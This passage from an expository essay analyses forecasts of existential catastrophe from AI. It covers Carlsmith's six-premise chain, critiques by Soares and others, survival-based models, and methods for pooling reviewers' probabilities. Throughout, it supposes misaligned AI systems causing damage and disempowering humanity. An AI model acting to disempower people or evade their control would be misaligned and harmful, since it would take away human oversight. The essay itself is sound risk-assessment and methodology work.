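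The Trump example is weaker evidence than it seems, because events with a 2% probability sometimes happen and Yudkowsky chose the example when Trump was already close to winning. The markets' 74% is more informative because it shows how much traders had learned from the early stages about the later ones. Yudkowsky also criticized the programmer Jeff Kaufman for using a long chain to estimate the chance that cryonics works, meaning that doctors can someday revive people who were frozen after death. Kaufman replied that his figures did assume that the earlier stages had happened, and that nobody had shown him another route of comparable probability. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy.

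Reluctance to give extreme figures can also push a total up. If someone thinks a premise has a 0.1% chance but enters 5% to avoid seeming overconfident, the total becomes 50 times too high. Reluctance makes the total too low only when the true conditional probabilities are near 100%. Soares thinks the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises are that high, but this is their main disagreement, so a skeptic has no reason to accept the correction.

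Carlsmith anticipated much of this criticism. The three-premise version in his appendix uses 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. This agreement isn't good evidence that his answer was independent of the number of premises, because he had tried to make the two versions agree and was used to thinking in terms of six. Soares also tried the six-premise version, with quick guesses of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%. His total fell from 77% to 69%, although he knew about the fallacy and was trying to avoid it. The longer chain lowered his answer by far less than the gap between his answer and Carlsmith's.

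In replies printed alongside Soares's comments, Carlsmith argues that some claims do depend on many things going a certain way, and that multiplying probabilities is the right way to judge them. His example is the prediction that next New Year's Day, shortly after you win the lottery, lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you. The skill lies in dividing an argument where the real uncertainties are. If something such as general incompetence in governments connects several premises, it should become a premise itself. He doubts that this would connect all of them, since how hard alignment is has little to do with how soon AI arrives. Using fewer premises can also hide how many things have to go wrong.

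He thinks his chain leaves out few routes, because almost any story of an AI takeover includes great damage and then disempowerment. His report lists some exceptions, and he adds cases where alignment is easy but people get it wrong anyway. He doesn't believe that all of these together make up close to half of the total risk. If they did, his 5% would become 10%, still far from 77%. He is more open to Soares's point about updating, and says he had been considering a higher figure for premise 5, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage overlap more with worlds of full disempowerment than his 40% implied.

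### Listing what survival requires

Soares also proposed starting from the opposite outcome. Carlsmith's appendix restates his premises in positive terms, such as "It won't be possible and financially feasible to build APS AI systems", and gives a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Soares objects that this changes only the wording. Survival still requires only one of the original premises to be false, so moderate probabilities for all of them will still make survival look very likely.

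Soares wanted a list of things that all have to go right. He gave an example with three requirements for humanity to survive to 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stressed that these were not his own numbers.

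Carlsmith found the example useful but doubted that survival requires all three. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and researchers who aren't very competent might still solve an easy problem. If humanity had a 50% chance of surviving when at least one requirement fails, the total chance of survival would be about 61% instead of 22.5%. This is the omitted-routes error again, but here the omitted routes lead to safety, so the estimate of catastrophe is too high.

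Lifland reached a similar view by thinking about board games, where players often aim for positions from which they are likely to win. For AI, that position would be a stable state where nobody deploys a system that could disempower humanity. He thought people who start by imagining a catastrophe tend to picture one system or one company, so they underestimate how many developers have to behave well. If each of 20 developers independently had a 5% chance of deploying a dangerous system, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64%. Lifland therefore thought very high probabilities for some premises might be justified even though they feel overconfident.

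Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in misuse, mediocre outcomes and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that the chance of reaching a state without dangerous deployments is important and said the report could have emphasized it more. Lifland answered that a state can be stable enough to prevent catastrophe without being close to ideal. Lifland's version therefore requires the forecaster to explain how the danger ends, but not to cover every way the future could fall short.

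A later survival-based model doesn't have the structure Soares wanted. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity could survive into the far future:

- Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of doing so.

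Any one of these layers of protection is enough to prevent catastrophe, so catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of working given that the earlier ones fail, the risk is about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is about 66%. A reader who is reluctant to give extreme figures will again get a fairly low number. In *What are the odds?*, a comment on an earlier version of the paper, Grossi (2025) argues that someone with no reason to favor one answer over another should arrive at a higher risk than one might first expect, because of how the layers relate to one another.

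The four stories are still a useful check on Carlsmith's chain. Cappelen and colleagues' method overstates the risk if it leaves out a way to survive, and Carlsmith's understates it if it leaves out a route to catastrophe. If both models had accurate conditional probabilities and used the same outcome and deadline, the true figure would lie between their results.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that small overestimates add up when someone sums the probabilities of many separate routes to catastrophe. Twelve mutually exclusive routes with a true probability of 2% each make 24%, but a forecaster who gives each route 5% because it sounds modest will report 60%. The post adds that people rarely add the probabilities explicitly and more often call the case "disjunctive", which makes the overestimate harder to notice.

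### The first two premises after 2023

The reviewers' figures for premise 1 are now out of date. Aschenbrenner gave his 25% in August 2021 (*Alignment report reviewer questions*), and Wallace's figure was 10%. In a discussion with Carlsmith, Soares argued that skeptics could no longer name clear obstacles to AGI. The best candidates he could think of were really good programming and theorem proving, and he believed that AI that did those well would be "a hair's breadth" from full AGI. Carlsmith thought AI might instead learn to do people's work gradually, managing short tasks well before long ones.

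AI can now do both. By late 2026 it was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and had proved famous mathematical conjectures open for decades. AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Carlsmith set a low threshold for APS systems, and more than 40 years remain until 2070, so a probability close to 100% for premise 1 is reasonable. Premise 2 has also become more probable, since companies now compete to sell agents that plan and act for their users. Progress so far also looks more gradual than Soares expected, because AI has overcome the two obstacles and full AGI did not immediately follow.

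The next table shows what happens to each product if the first two premises become certain and the other figures stay the same. For Soares, who had no premise about incentives, only premise 1 changes. Wallace's missing sixth premise counts as 100%, so his results are upper limits. The second anonymous reviewer left premise 3 blank, so that product can't be calculated.

| Forecaster | Product of original figures | With premises 1 and 2 certain |
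|---|---|---|
| Soares | 77% | 90% |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 63% |
| Lifland | 30% | 51% |
| Nanda | 9% | 28% |
| Levinstein | 11% | 23% |
| Wallace | 1.7% | 21% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 8% |
| Anonymous 1 | 2.3% | 5% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Superforecasters' medians | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 0.00015% |

Wallace's figure rises more than tenfold and passes Carlsmith's, because most of his doubt was about whether APS systems would be feasible in time. The superforecasters' figure hardly changes, because they already thought both premises likely. Soares's product was about 190 times Garfinkel's and is now about 53 times Garfinkel's. Timelines and incentives therefore explain part of the disagreement between Soares and Garfinkel, but most of it is about what happens once the systems exist.

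These are not the forecasters' current beliefs. Their figures for premises 3 to 6 covered every way that APS systems might have become feasible by 2070, including in the 2060s after decades of safety research. An early arrival leaves less time for that research and more years in which a catastrophe could happen before 2070. Soares, for one, told Carlsmith that humanity's odds would be much better if AGI came after 2070.

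Wallace suspected that nobody could build an APS system without first understanding a good deal about how AI comes to have goals, and that this understanding would also make alignment easier. If companies build such systems without it, one of his main reasons for assigning 30% to premise 3 no longer applies, and the 21% in the table is no longer a reliable upper limit.

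## Pooling the numbers

Pooling combines several people's probabilities into one using a fixed rule, such as an average. Applied to the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers, reasonable rules give results from about 1% to about 15%.

### Nine reviewers, five results

Nine of the twelve reviewers gave a probability for all six premises. Multiplying each reviewer's six probabilities together gives nine overall probabilities. The lowest is Thorstad's 0.00002%, and the highest are Lifland's 30.0% and Kokotajlo's 43.5%. Here are five ways to combine their answers into one number.

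| Method | Pooled probability |
|---|---|
| Mean of the nine totals | 11.2% |
| Median for each premise, then multiply | 9.6% |
| Mean for each premise, then multiply | 5.6% |
| Median of the nine totals | 3.5% |
| Geometric mean of the odds of the nine totals | 1.3% |

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who gave the highest totals, contribute 73% of the mean, and six of the nine reviewers gave totals below it. The median is Tarsney's total, 3.5%, and it would be the same if Kokotajlo had been certain of catastrophe.

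The reviewers' medians for the six premises are 65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%, which multiply to 9.6%, nearly three times their median total. For the superforecasters, the product of the medians was only a fifth of the median total. The reviewers' product is higher than their median total because one low estimate is enough to make a person's total small, but it hardly affects the median for that premise if few others share it. For example, the first anonymous reviewer was well above the median on premises 1, 3 and 5, but an estimate of 10% for premise 4 reduced that person's total to 2.3%.

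The last method takes the geometric mean of the odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A modeler multiplies the nine people's odds, takes the ninth root and converts the result back to a probability. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, or log odds, and converting back gives the same answer. This method responds to how many times larger or smaller one person's odds are than another's, so Thorstad's total of about 1 in 4.5 million has a huge effect. Without it, the result rises from 1.3% to about 5%.

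These figures leave out Soares, Wallace and the second anonymous reviewer, whose answers did not fit the six-premise chain. Including their stated totals raises the mean to about 15%.

### Why the order of averaging matters

The mean of the totals is twice the product of the premise means because people who give a high probability for one premise tend to give high probabilities for others. For two premises, with X and Y as the probabilities each person gives them, the relationship is:

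E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

E means the average across the reviewers. Cov(X, Y), the covariance, is positive if reviewers with above-average figures for X tend to have above-average figures for Y.

Premises 3 (alignment is hard) and 5 (the damage grows to full disempowerment) show the effect. Their means are 52.2% and 53.3%, which multiply to 27.8%. Multiplying each reviewer's own two figures and then averaging the nine results gives 35.3%. The difference, 7.5 percentage points, is the covariance. The correlation between the two sets of answers is 0.91, and it is still 0.86 without Thorstad.

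This link is plausible, because someone who expects researchers and governments to be competent has a reason to give low figures for both premises. But premises 1 and 2 are negatively correlated (about −0.43), meaning reviewers who thought APS systems were more feasible tended to see weaker incentives to build them.

The same formula works for longer chains if X is the running product so far and Y is the next premise.

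| Premise | Simple mean | Product of the means so far | Mean of the reviewers' running products | Mean weighted by probability of getting that far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 61.9% | 61.9% | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 67.2% | 41.6% | 39.7% | 64.1% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 52.2% | 21.7% | 24.4% | 61.6% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 57.6% | 12.5% | 16.2% | 66.1% |
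| 5. Full disempowerment | 53.3% | 6.7% | 11.9% | 73.7% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 83.8% | 5.6% | 11.2% | 94.0% |

The gap between the two running figures grows most at premise 5. After four premises, Kokotajlo's product is 47% and Lifland's is 39%, and they then give premise 5 95% and 80%. Thorstad gives it 0.5%, but his running product is already below 0.01%. His answer therefore has almost no effect on the mean of the running products, although it counts as much as anyone else's in the simple mean for premise 5.

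The last column shows how to average premise by premise and still get 11.2%. It weights each reviewer's answer by the probability that reviewer gave to all the earlier premises coming true. This makes sense because each premise is conditional on the earlier ones, and if those had come true, the reviewers who had thought them likely would be more credible.

An example with two people and two events shows where the extra probability comes from. Ann thinks X and Y each have a 90% chance and are independent, meaning that neither affects the probability of the other, so she puts the chance of both at 81%. Ben also thinks they are independent, but he gives each a 10% chance, so he puts the chance of both at 1%. Averaging their probabilities gives X and Y a 50% chance each and a 41% chance of both. If X and Y were independent in the averaged view, the chance of both would be 25%.

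Ann and Ben agree that the events are independent, but averaging their forecasts makes the events dependent. Learning that X happened would raise the averaged probability of Y from 50% to 82%, because X is evidence that Ann is right, and Ann also expects Y. If Ann and Ben are equally likely to be the one who is right about both events, the probability that both happen is 41%. It would be 25% if knowing who was right about X didn't help us predict who was right about Y.

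### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

Statisticians call a weighted average of probabilities a linear pool. A geometric or logarithmic pool averages their logarithms instead and converts the result back into probabilities. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) lists the problem in Ann and Ben's case among the arguments against linear pooling, and notes that each method succeeds where the other fails. If we apply the geometric pool to the four possible combinations of X and Y, each combination gets 25%, so X and Y stay independent.

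*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) formally states the requirement that if everyone thinks two events are independent, the pooled view should treat them as independent too. It also describes weaker versions, including one that applies only to a chosen list of primary events. The requirement matters for pooling whole graphs because a missing arrow in a Bayesian network is a claim about independence, and a modeler who averages two people's networks may need to add an arrow that neither person drew.

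For AI risk, though, dependence in the average isn't necessarily an error. Like a switch in a merged graph, it lets evidence for one person's account of AI affect every premise that the account covers.

The two pools also respond differently to evidence. Suppose Ann and Ben see something that has a 90% chance of appearing if X is true and a 10% chance if it isn't. Ann's probability for X rises from 90% to 98.8% and Ben's from 10% to 50%, so the mean of their probabilities is now 74.4%. If they had averaged first, the evidence would have raised their shared 50% to 90%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 90% in either order. The linear pool doesn't, because it keeps Ann's and Ben's weights equal even though Ann predicted the evidence better. She gave it an 82% chance of appearing, and Ben gave it only 18%. If the modeler raised her weight from 50% to 82% after seeing the evidence, the linear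 pool would also give 90% in either order.

The geometric pool has its own problem, which is that its result depends on how finely the modeler divides the outcomes. Suppose one forecaster gives AI takeover a 1% chance and catastrophic misuse 9%, and another gives them 9% and 1%. The two outcomes can't both happen, so each forecaster gives catastrophe a 10% chance, and pooling those totals gives 10%. But pooling each outcome separately by the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.1% for takeover and 3.1% for misuse, which add up to only about 6.1%. A linear pool gives 10% either way.

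No pooling rule can be consistent both when evidence arrives and when someone adds up the parts of an outcome. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), which compares these rules for tracking materials through an economy, credits this point to O'Hagan and colleagues. It also gives a reply from Lindley and from Genest and Zidek, who argued that a pooled distribution isn't any single person's belief, so it doesn't have to behave like one. The reply is fair, but if 11.2% isn't anyone's belief, a funder needs some other reason to act on it.

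*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) instead examines when each rule is exactly right, given how the sources relate to the evidence. The geometric pool is right, for example, when two reports repeat the same evidence, or when each summarizes a sample of the same size and the modeler wants to average the samples. Another rule adds the log odds instead of averaging them. If two people start from even odds and entirely separate evidence brings each of them down to 10%, the combined evidence implies about 1.2%.

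Extremizing falls between these two rules. It averages the log odds and then multiplies the average by a number greater than 1. Studies cited in *Every pooling rule has its world* found that this improved scores in forecasting tournaments, where participants often know different things. For the nine reviewers, a multiplier of 1.5 would lower the pooled risk from 1.3% to 0.16%. This adjustment would be hard to justify because the reviewers had all read the same report and nobody can score their forecasts yet.

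*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who knows nothing about a subject and hears a probability of 10% from one expert and 1% from another. The mean of the probabilities is 5.5%, while averaging the log odds gives 3.2%. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be right, 5.5% is correct. Some people who usually prefer to average log odds use the mean of the probabilities when combining models whose assumptions can't all be true.

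The best argument for averaging log odds is that the plain mean gives little weight to large relative differences near 0% and 100%. It barely distinguishes a forecast of 99% from one of 99.99%, although the second implies that failure is a hundred times less likely. But because log odds are sensitive to these differences, a pooled result can depend on a distinction nobody can judge reliably. If Thorstad's total had been 0.002%, a hundred times higher but still negligible for most purposes, the geometric mean of the nine reviewers' odds would have been 2.2% instead of 1.3%. If he had entered zero for any premise, the pooled result would have been zero, whatever the other eight reviewers thought.

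### "Dissolving AI Risk"

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by a writer who uses the name Froolow, takes premise-by-premise pooling much further. Froolow entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker, which offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates. The fund's central estimate was a 15% probability of catastrophe if someone invents AGI. Froolow argues that the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is probably much lower.

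He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. His questions followed Carlsmith's chain, except that they had no 2070 deadline and assumed that AGI had been invented. He added a question about whether people would deliberately give AGI a catastrophic task, to exclude misuse. The averages for the six steps multiplied to 18.7%, not far from the 23.2% average when he asked for the overall risk directly.

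Froolow then generated 5,000 synthetic estimates by computer. Each was the product of six answers, one per question, with a respondent picked at random separately for each question. The geometric mean of the odds of these estimates was about 1.6%. Just over half of the estimates were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or higher.

Froolow explains the low results by pointing out that high and low draws don't cancel out in a product. Four draws of 60% and one of 10% give about 1.3%. Even a sixth draw of 100%, the highest possible, would leave the product at 1.3%. He concludes that our world is probably low-risk, and that a smaller number of very high-risk possible worlds raise the average.

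This conclusion depends on the choices to mix answers from different people and to summarize the results with the geometric mean of the odds. The covariance formula helps separate these two choices. Froolow later calculated both kinds of average for the synthetic estimates and for the products of each respondent's own answers.

| | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic estimates | about 9.6% | 1.6% |
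| Respondents' own products | about 17.3% | 2.3% |

Mixing the answers cuts the mean nearly in half, because random draws remove the covariance between steps. The mean can be found without the simulation by multiplying the plain means for the six questions, which gives 9.7%, as the formula predicts for independent draws. The choice of average makes a larger difference, a factor of about six for the synthetic estimates and more than seven for the real respondents.

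A reader of the essay objected to the mixing with an example in which one respondent gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Picking each step's answer at random from the two respondents creates 64 possible combinations, with a mean of 2.6%. Only two of these match either respondent's view. The other 62 are hybrids, like those that shared nodes create in a merged graph. The nine Carlsmith reviewers produce 531,441 combinations, of which only nine match a real reviewer's view. Many of the hybrids would be very odd, such as one that pairs Thorstad's 0.1% chance that alignment is hard with Kokotajlo's 95% chance that the resulting damage would end in full disempowerment.

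Froolow called this the strongest argument against his method, which he described in the essay as "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". He replied that the correlations in his survey were larger than chance would produce but came mostly from the question about alignment, and that he knew of no strong theoretical reason to expect any two steps to be closely linked. He had already merged some steps and run the simulation with four steps to test whether redundant ones were causing the result. Very low-risk results became less common, but the geometric mean barely changed. He estimated that correlation lowered his headline figure by very roughly half, and didn't think this mattered much for a subject where estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

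These replies are a better defense of the 1.6% figure than of the mixing. Merging steps shortens the chain but still doesn't keep each person's answers together. The geometric mean is also a poor test of the mixing, because mixing affects it much less. If everyone has answered every question, shuffling answers among people doesn't change the geometric mean of their probabilities, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Froolow's geometric mean uses odds, which are almost equal to probabilities when the probabilities are small. He thought missing answers explained at least part of the change from 2.3% to 1.6%.

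Betting is a better test of the geometric mean. Suppose two equally credible models give an event a 1% and a 49% chance, and one of them is right. A bet that pays $80 if the event happens and loses $20 if it doesn't is worth taking at any probability above 20%. The arithmetic mean is 25% and the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 9%, so only someone using the arithmetic mean would accept. Over many such bets, with each model right half the time, they would gain an average of $5 per bet. The Future Fund had asked for probabilities that represent fair betting odds, so the arithmetic mean is more appropriate if the estimates come from rival models like these.

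Froolow prefers the geometric mean, but says his main point is about the whole distribution. He compares planning for the average risk to a shop ordering trousers for customers with 1.97 legs, the average number per person. Safety measures that suit a high-risk world could be wasteful in a low-risk one, so he wants funders to find out which world they are in.

His distribution shows different opinions, not different possible worlds. Two respondents may both enter 50% for a step, one because she thinks it is like a coin toss, the other because he thinks alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible and has no idea which. Only the second believes that research could reveal a low-risk or high-risk world, but their answers are identical. So the finding that half of the synthetic estimates are below 3% doesn't mean there is a 50% chance that the real risk is below 3%.

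### Why uncertainty seems to lower the risk

The MTAIR team's interactive version of Carlsmith's chain includes a similar calculation. Users can replace each premise's single probability with a range of probabilities that reflects how much the reviewers disagreed. The software converts the reviewers' answers to log odds, measures how widely they vary, and fits a normal distribution (a bell curve) around their median. It then converts the curve back into probabilities, producing a logit-normal distribution, which stays between 0% and 100%. For example, if a premise has a median of 50% and the log odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, about two thirds of the distribution lies between 18% and 82%.

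The software repeatedly draws a value for each premise from these distributions and multiplies the values. Half of the resulting hypothetical experts put the risk below 1%, and a tenth put it above 15%. The nine real reviewers were more worried, with only three totals below 1% and two of 30% or more. The fitted curves may explain some of this difference, but the software also draws the premises independently, so it creates invented believers much as Froolow's method does. The team acknowledges that the model leaves out covariances that are probably not zero. It also doubts that anyone could defend a decision based on one aggregated probability when experts vary so much.

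Gradually widening the ranges around Carlsmith's own figures lowered the median risk from about 5% to about 0.75% but hardly changed the mean. This looks paradoxical, because being less sure about each premise shouldn't make the world safer.

As a smaller example, suppose catastrophe requires two independent steps, each with a 50% chance. The risk is then 25%. Now suppose the modeler isn't sure about either figure, and thinks 10%, 50% and 90% are equally plausible for each step. The nine possible products are 1%, 5%, 5%, 9%, 9%, 25%, 45%, 45% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is still 25%, because the two uncertain figures are independent and so the mean of their product equals the product of their means.

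If survival requires two steps instead, the effect reverses. If each step has a 50% chance of success, the chance of survival is 25% and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. With the same three possible values for each step, the median chance of survival falls to 9%, so the median risk of catastrophe rises to 91%, while the mean risk stays at 75%.

| | Risk with 50% for each step | Median risk with uncertain steps | Mean risk with uncertain steps |
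|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe requires both steps | 25% | 9% | 25% |
| Survival requires both steps | 75% | 91% | 75% |

Rewording Carlsmith's premises as negatives would leave the median and mean unchanged, so it would not produce this reversal. The reversal requires a different claim about the world, such as Soares's view that several things all have to go right. The two structures reflect a disagreement about AI, which explains the difference between 25% and 75% in the table. Uncertainty about the steps adds nothing to either mean.

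In MTAIR's model, the mean falls very slightly as the ranges widen, because the software keeps each premise's median fixed. A premise with a median of 95% has far more room below the median than above it, so a wider range lowers its mean. If the software held the premise means fixed instead, the mean of their product would not change.

Froolow borrowed his sampling method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had applied it to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilizations when the galaxy might be expected to contain many. Uncertainty matters there because the answer depends on how likely the number of civilizations is to be zero, which the average doesn't tell us. If a coin toss decided whether the universe would contain ten billion alien civilizations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would still be a 50% chance of seeing none. For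 AI, the uncertain quantity is itself the probability of a catastrophe. If we think 1% and 49% are equally likely to be the right probability, the chance of catastrophe is the mean, 25%. A falling median therefore doesn't show that the risk is lower.

### Checks for a pooled figure

Anyone who publishes a pooled figure should calculate it both by multiplying each person's answers and then averaging the products, and by averaging the answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages. Using means, the nine reviewers' answers give 11.2% the first way and 5.6% the second. The first is the better default because it preserves the links between a person's answers, but a person's product may not be their final view. Using the totals that the nine reviewers stated themselves, including Kokotajlo's 65% instead of his product of 44%, raises the mean to 13.6%. Publishing every person's full set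 of answers, rather than only a table of medians, lets readers do all of these calculations.

The next check is to add back anyone the method excluded. The mean for all twelve reviewers rises to 15.0%, using the products for the nine and stated totals for the other three, while the median falls from 3.5% to 2.9%. Soares accounts for the rise in the mean, which falls to 9.3% if we add only Wallace and the second anonymous reviewer. Soares isn't among the nine because he answered a shorter chain, and he thinks long chains make the risk look too low. Requiring an answer to all six premises therefore excludes the most worried reviewer for a reason closely connected with his disagreement. Excluded people won't always be more worried than the rest, and skeptics who reject the whole chain may not have given a total to add.

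Another test is to pool the chances of survival as well as the chances of catastrophe, and check that the two results add up to 100%. The plain mean and the geometric mean of the odds both pass. The geometric mean of the probabilities fails: for the nine reviewers, pooling their probabilities of catastrophe gives a 1.2% risk, but pooling their probabilities of survival and subtracting the result from 100% gives 12.6%. If a modeler has used medians or ranges, it is also worth building a chain in which survival requires several steps, and checking whether more uncertainty moves the reported risk in the opposite direction.

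Finally, the modeler should remove one person at a time and recalculate. Removing Thorstad or Kokotajlo, who have the lowest and highest totals of the nine, changes the result substantially.

| Method | All nine | Without Thorstad | Without Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the totals | 11.2% | 12.6% | 7.1% |
| Product of the premise medians | 9.6% | 10.9% | 6.5% |
| Product of the premise means | 5.6% | 7.8% | 4.0% |
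| Median of the totals | 3.5% | 6.3% | 2.9% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.3% | 5.2% | 0.8% |

The mean of the totals depends heavily on Kokotajlo's answer, and the geometric mean depends even more on Thorstad's. Removing Thorstad's answer also nearly doubles the median. Extreme answers usually affect the median less, but this group is small and the answers near its middle are far apart.

A larger survey can have the same problem. When Froolow removed the most extreme answers from his survey at a reader's suggestion, his geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The Future Fund had given 3% as an example of a figure low enough to change its plans substantially, so a few extreme answers determined whether Froolow's result fell below that level.

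## Weighting whole models instead of merging them

The pooling methods in the previous section work only for people who answered the same list of questions. A mixture of models requires less. The modeler leaves each model unchanged inside and averages only the final probabilities:

P = wA + (1 − w)B

A and B are the two models' probabilities of catastrophe, and w is the weight on the first model, from 0 to 1. One model can be a chain of six premises and the other a base rate, because a variable in one needs no counterpart in the other. The result is the same as from a merged graph in which a single switch governs every disputed node, but nobody has to draw the graph. Each model's assumptions stay together, so the calculation never combines some assumptions from one model with some from the other.

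A and B have to be probabilities of the same outcome by the same date. Narayanan and Kapoor's model gives no probability, so it can't be used here. The modeler also has to get w from another source, because the two models don't supply it.

### Inside and outside weights in MTAIR's model

The MTAIR team used a mixture in its interactive version of Carlsmith's chain, built in the modeling program Analytica. For the inside view, a user enters her own probabilities for the six premises and chooses how much weight to give her answers and those of each of Carlsmith's reviewers. For the outside view, she considers several broad arguments and enters the risk that those arguments alone imply, from 0 (no risk) to 1 (certain catastrophe).

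One of these arguments supports a higher figure by comparing advanced AI to a second intelligent species, since humans used their intelligence to displace other animals. The record of failed doom predictions supports a lower figure. The team suggests that such predictions often fail because the people making them underestimate how much others will do to prevent a disaster. Another argument for a lower figure is that any given century is unlikely to be the most important in history, so a theory that makes ours decisive deserves suspicion. Holden Karnofsky replies that economic growth is now too fast to last more than a few thousand years, so the present is already unusual.

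The user then chooses how much the inside view counts relative to the outside view, whose weight is fixed at 1. A setting of 3 makes w 75%. If the inside view gives 5% and the outside view gives 1%, the combined risk is 4%. The research fellows at the 2023 workshop on the model thought its default setting gave the outside view too little weight. They suggested weighting the two equally, which would lower the combined risk in this example to 3%. Their reasons included that market prices didn't seem to reflect an expectation of transformative AI soon and that few people had examined the arguments for AI risk closely.

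The MTAIR team admits that deeply merging an inside view with an outside view seems nearly impossible. The failure of past doom predictions may be a reason to lower Carlsmith's total probability, but it doesn't show whether to lower the probability of premise 3 or premise 5. The model therefore combines the two views only at the end. Its diagram, in the chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* of Meyer's thesis, shows Carlsmith's premises leading to one probability, the outside-view estimates in a separate corner, and a weighting step that combines them into the final figure.

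Some outside-view arguments aren't estimates of risk. If long-range forecasts made without feedback are often wrong, we have reason to distrust Carlsmith's 5%, but not to favor 1% over 20%.

Doubts of this kind have a natural place in a mixture. *Probing the improbable* (2010) observes that an expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability on the assumption that the argument behind the calculation is watertight. The full probability is then:

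P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Here w is the probability that the argument is sound. Doubt about the argument proportionally affects very low estimates most. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the reasoning behind a 0.12% estimate is flawed, and that the risk would be 5% if it were. The overall risk is then about 0.36%, three times the original estimate. The same doubt would lower a 20% estimate only to about 19%.

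### The two camps as a mixture

In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the skeptics. These medians can go into a mixture because both groups answered the same question. Treating each median as the output of one model is a simplification, since the members of a group had different reasons for their answers.

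With equal weights, the mixture is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.12%, or about 10%. The geometric mean of the two odds, 0.25 and 0.0012, corresponds to a probability of 1.7%. If one of the two models is right and we have no idea which, 10% is the appropriate figure, for the same reason as in the earlier betting example.

| Weight on the concerned model | Mixture |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 1.1% |
| 25% | 5.1% |
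| 50% | 10.1% |
| 75% | 15.0% |
| 95% | 19.0% |

Nearly all of the result comes from the concerned model. If the skeptics had said 0.012% instead of 0.12%, the equal-weight mixture would still be 10.0%. The mixture is about 20% multiplied by w, the weight on the concerned model, so a dispute about the risk becomes a dispute about w. Anyone who wants a figure below 1% has to be more than 95% confident in the skeptical model.

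Skeptics have reason to be wary of weighting whole models. Suppose someone proposes a new model that puts the risk at 50% without any evidence, and the modeler gives it a weight of 10% out of courtesy. It adds 5 percentage points to the total, and no skeptical model can lower it by a comparable amount. Even a small weight therefore needs an argument for it.

Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because they depend on how the modeler counts the models. The MTAIR team mentions that by some counts there are as many as five partly overlapping worldviews among people who work on AI risk. If a modeler listed two versions of the concerned model and one skeptical model, each with a third of the weight, the mixture's estimate would rise from 10% to 13%. Seismologists have the same difficulty with overlapping earthquake models. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty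 in PSHA* (probabilistic seismic hazard analysis), write that a model's weight should reflect how strongly it correlates with the others as well as how much confidence it deserves.

Evidence can also change the weights. Suppose the concerned model gives a 60% chance that AI will pass some milestone by next year, and the skeptical model gives 20%. If AI passes it, that result was three times as likely under the concerned model, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between the models by three, from 1:1 to 3:1. This raises w to 75% and the mixture to about 15%. The concerned model still gives a 20% chance of catastrophe, and the skeptical model still gives 0.12%.

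The probability that AI doesn't pass the milestone is 40% under the concerned model and 80% under the skeptical one. If it doesn't pass, the concerned model's weight falls to a third and the mixture falls to 6.7%. The equal-weight mixture gives the milestone a 40% chance, and 40% of 15.0% plus 60% of 6.7% comes to 10.1%, the starting figure. Someone using the mixture therefore can't expect the evidence to raise or lower the estimate on average. The geometric mean of the odds would stay at 1.7% either way, because it depends only on the two final estimates and their fixed weights.

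This example assumes that the milestone affects only our view of which model is right. It might also lead the concerned camp to raise its 20% or the skeptics to raise their 0.12%. The modeler would then have to update A and B as well as w. If both models give the milestone the same probability, seeing it leaves w unchanged, however surprising it is.

### Bayesian model averaging

Statisticians call this way of updating a mixture Bayesian model averaging. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the general rule for any number of models:

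P(outcome | data) = sum over all models of P(outcome | model, data) × P(model | data)

The last term is each model's weight, which is proportional to its previous weight multiplied by the probability the model gave to the data. The weights must add up to 100%.

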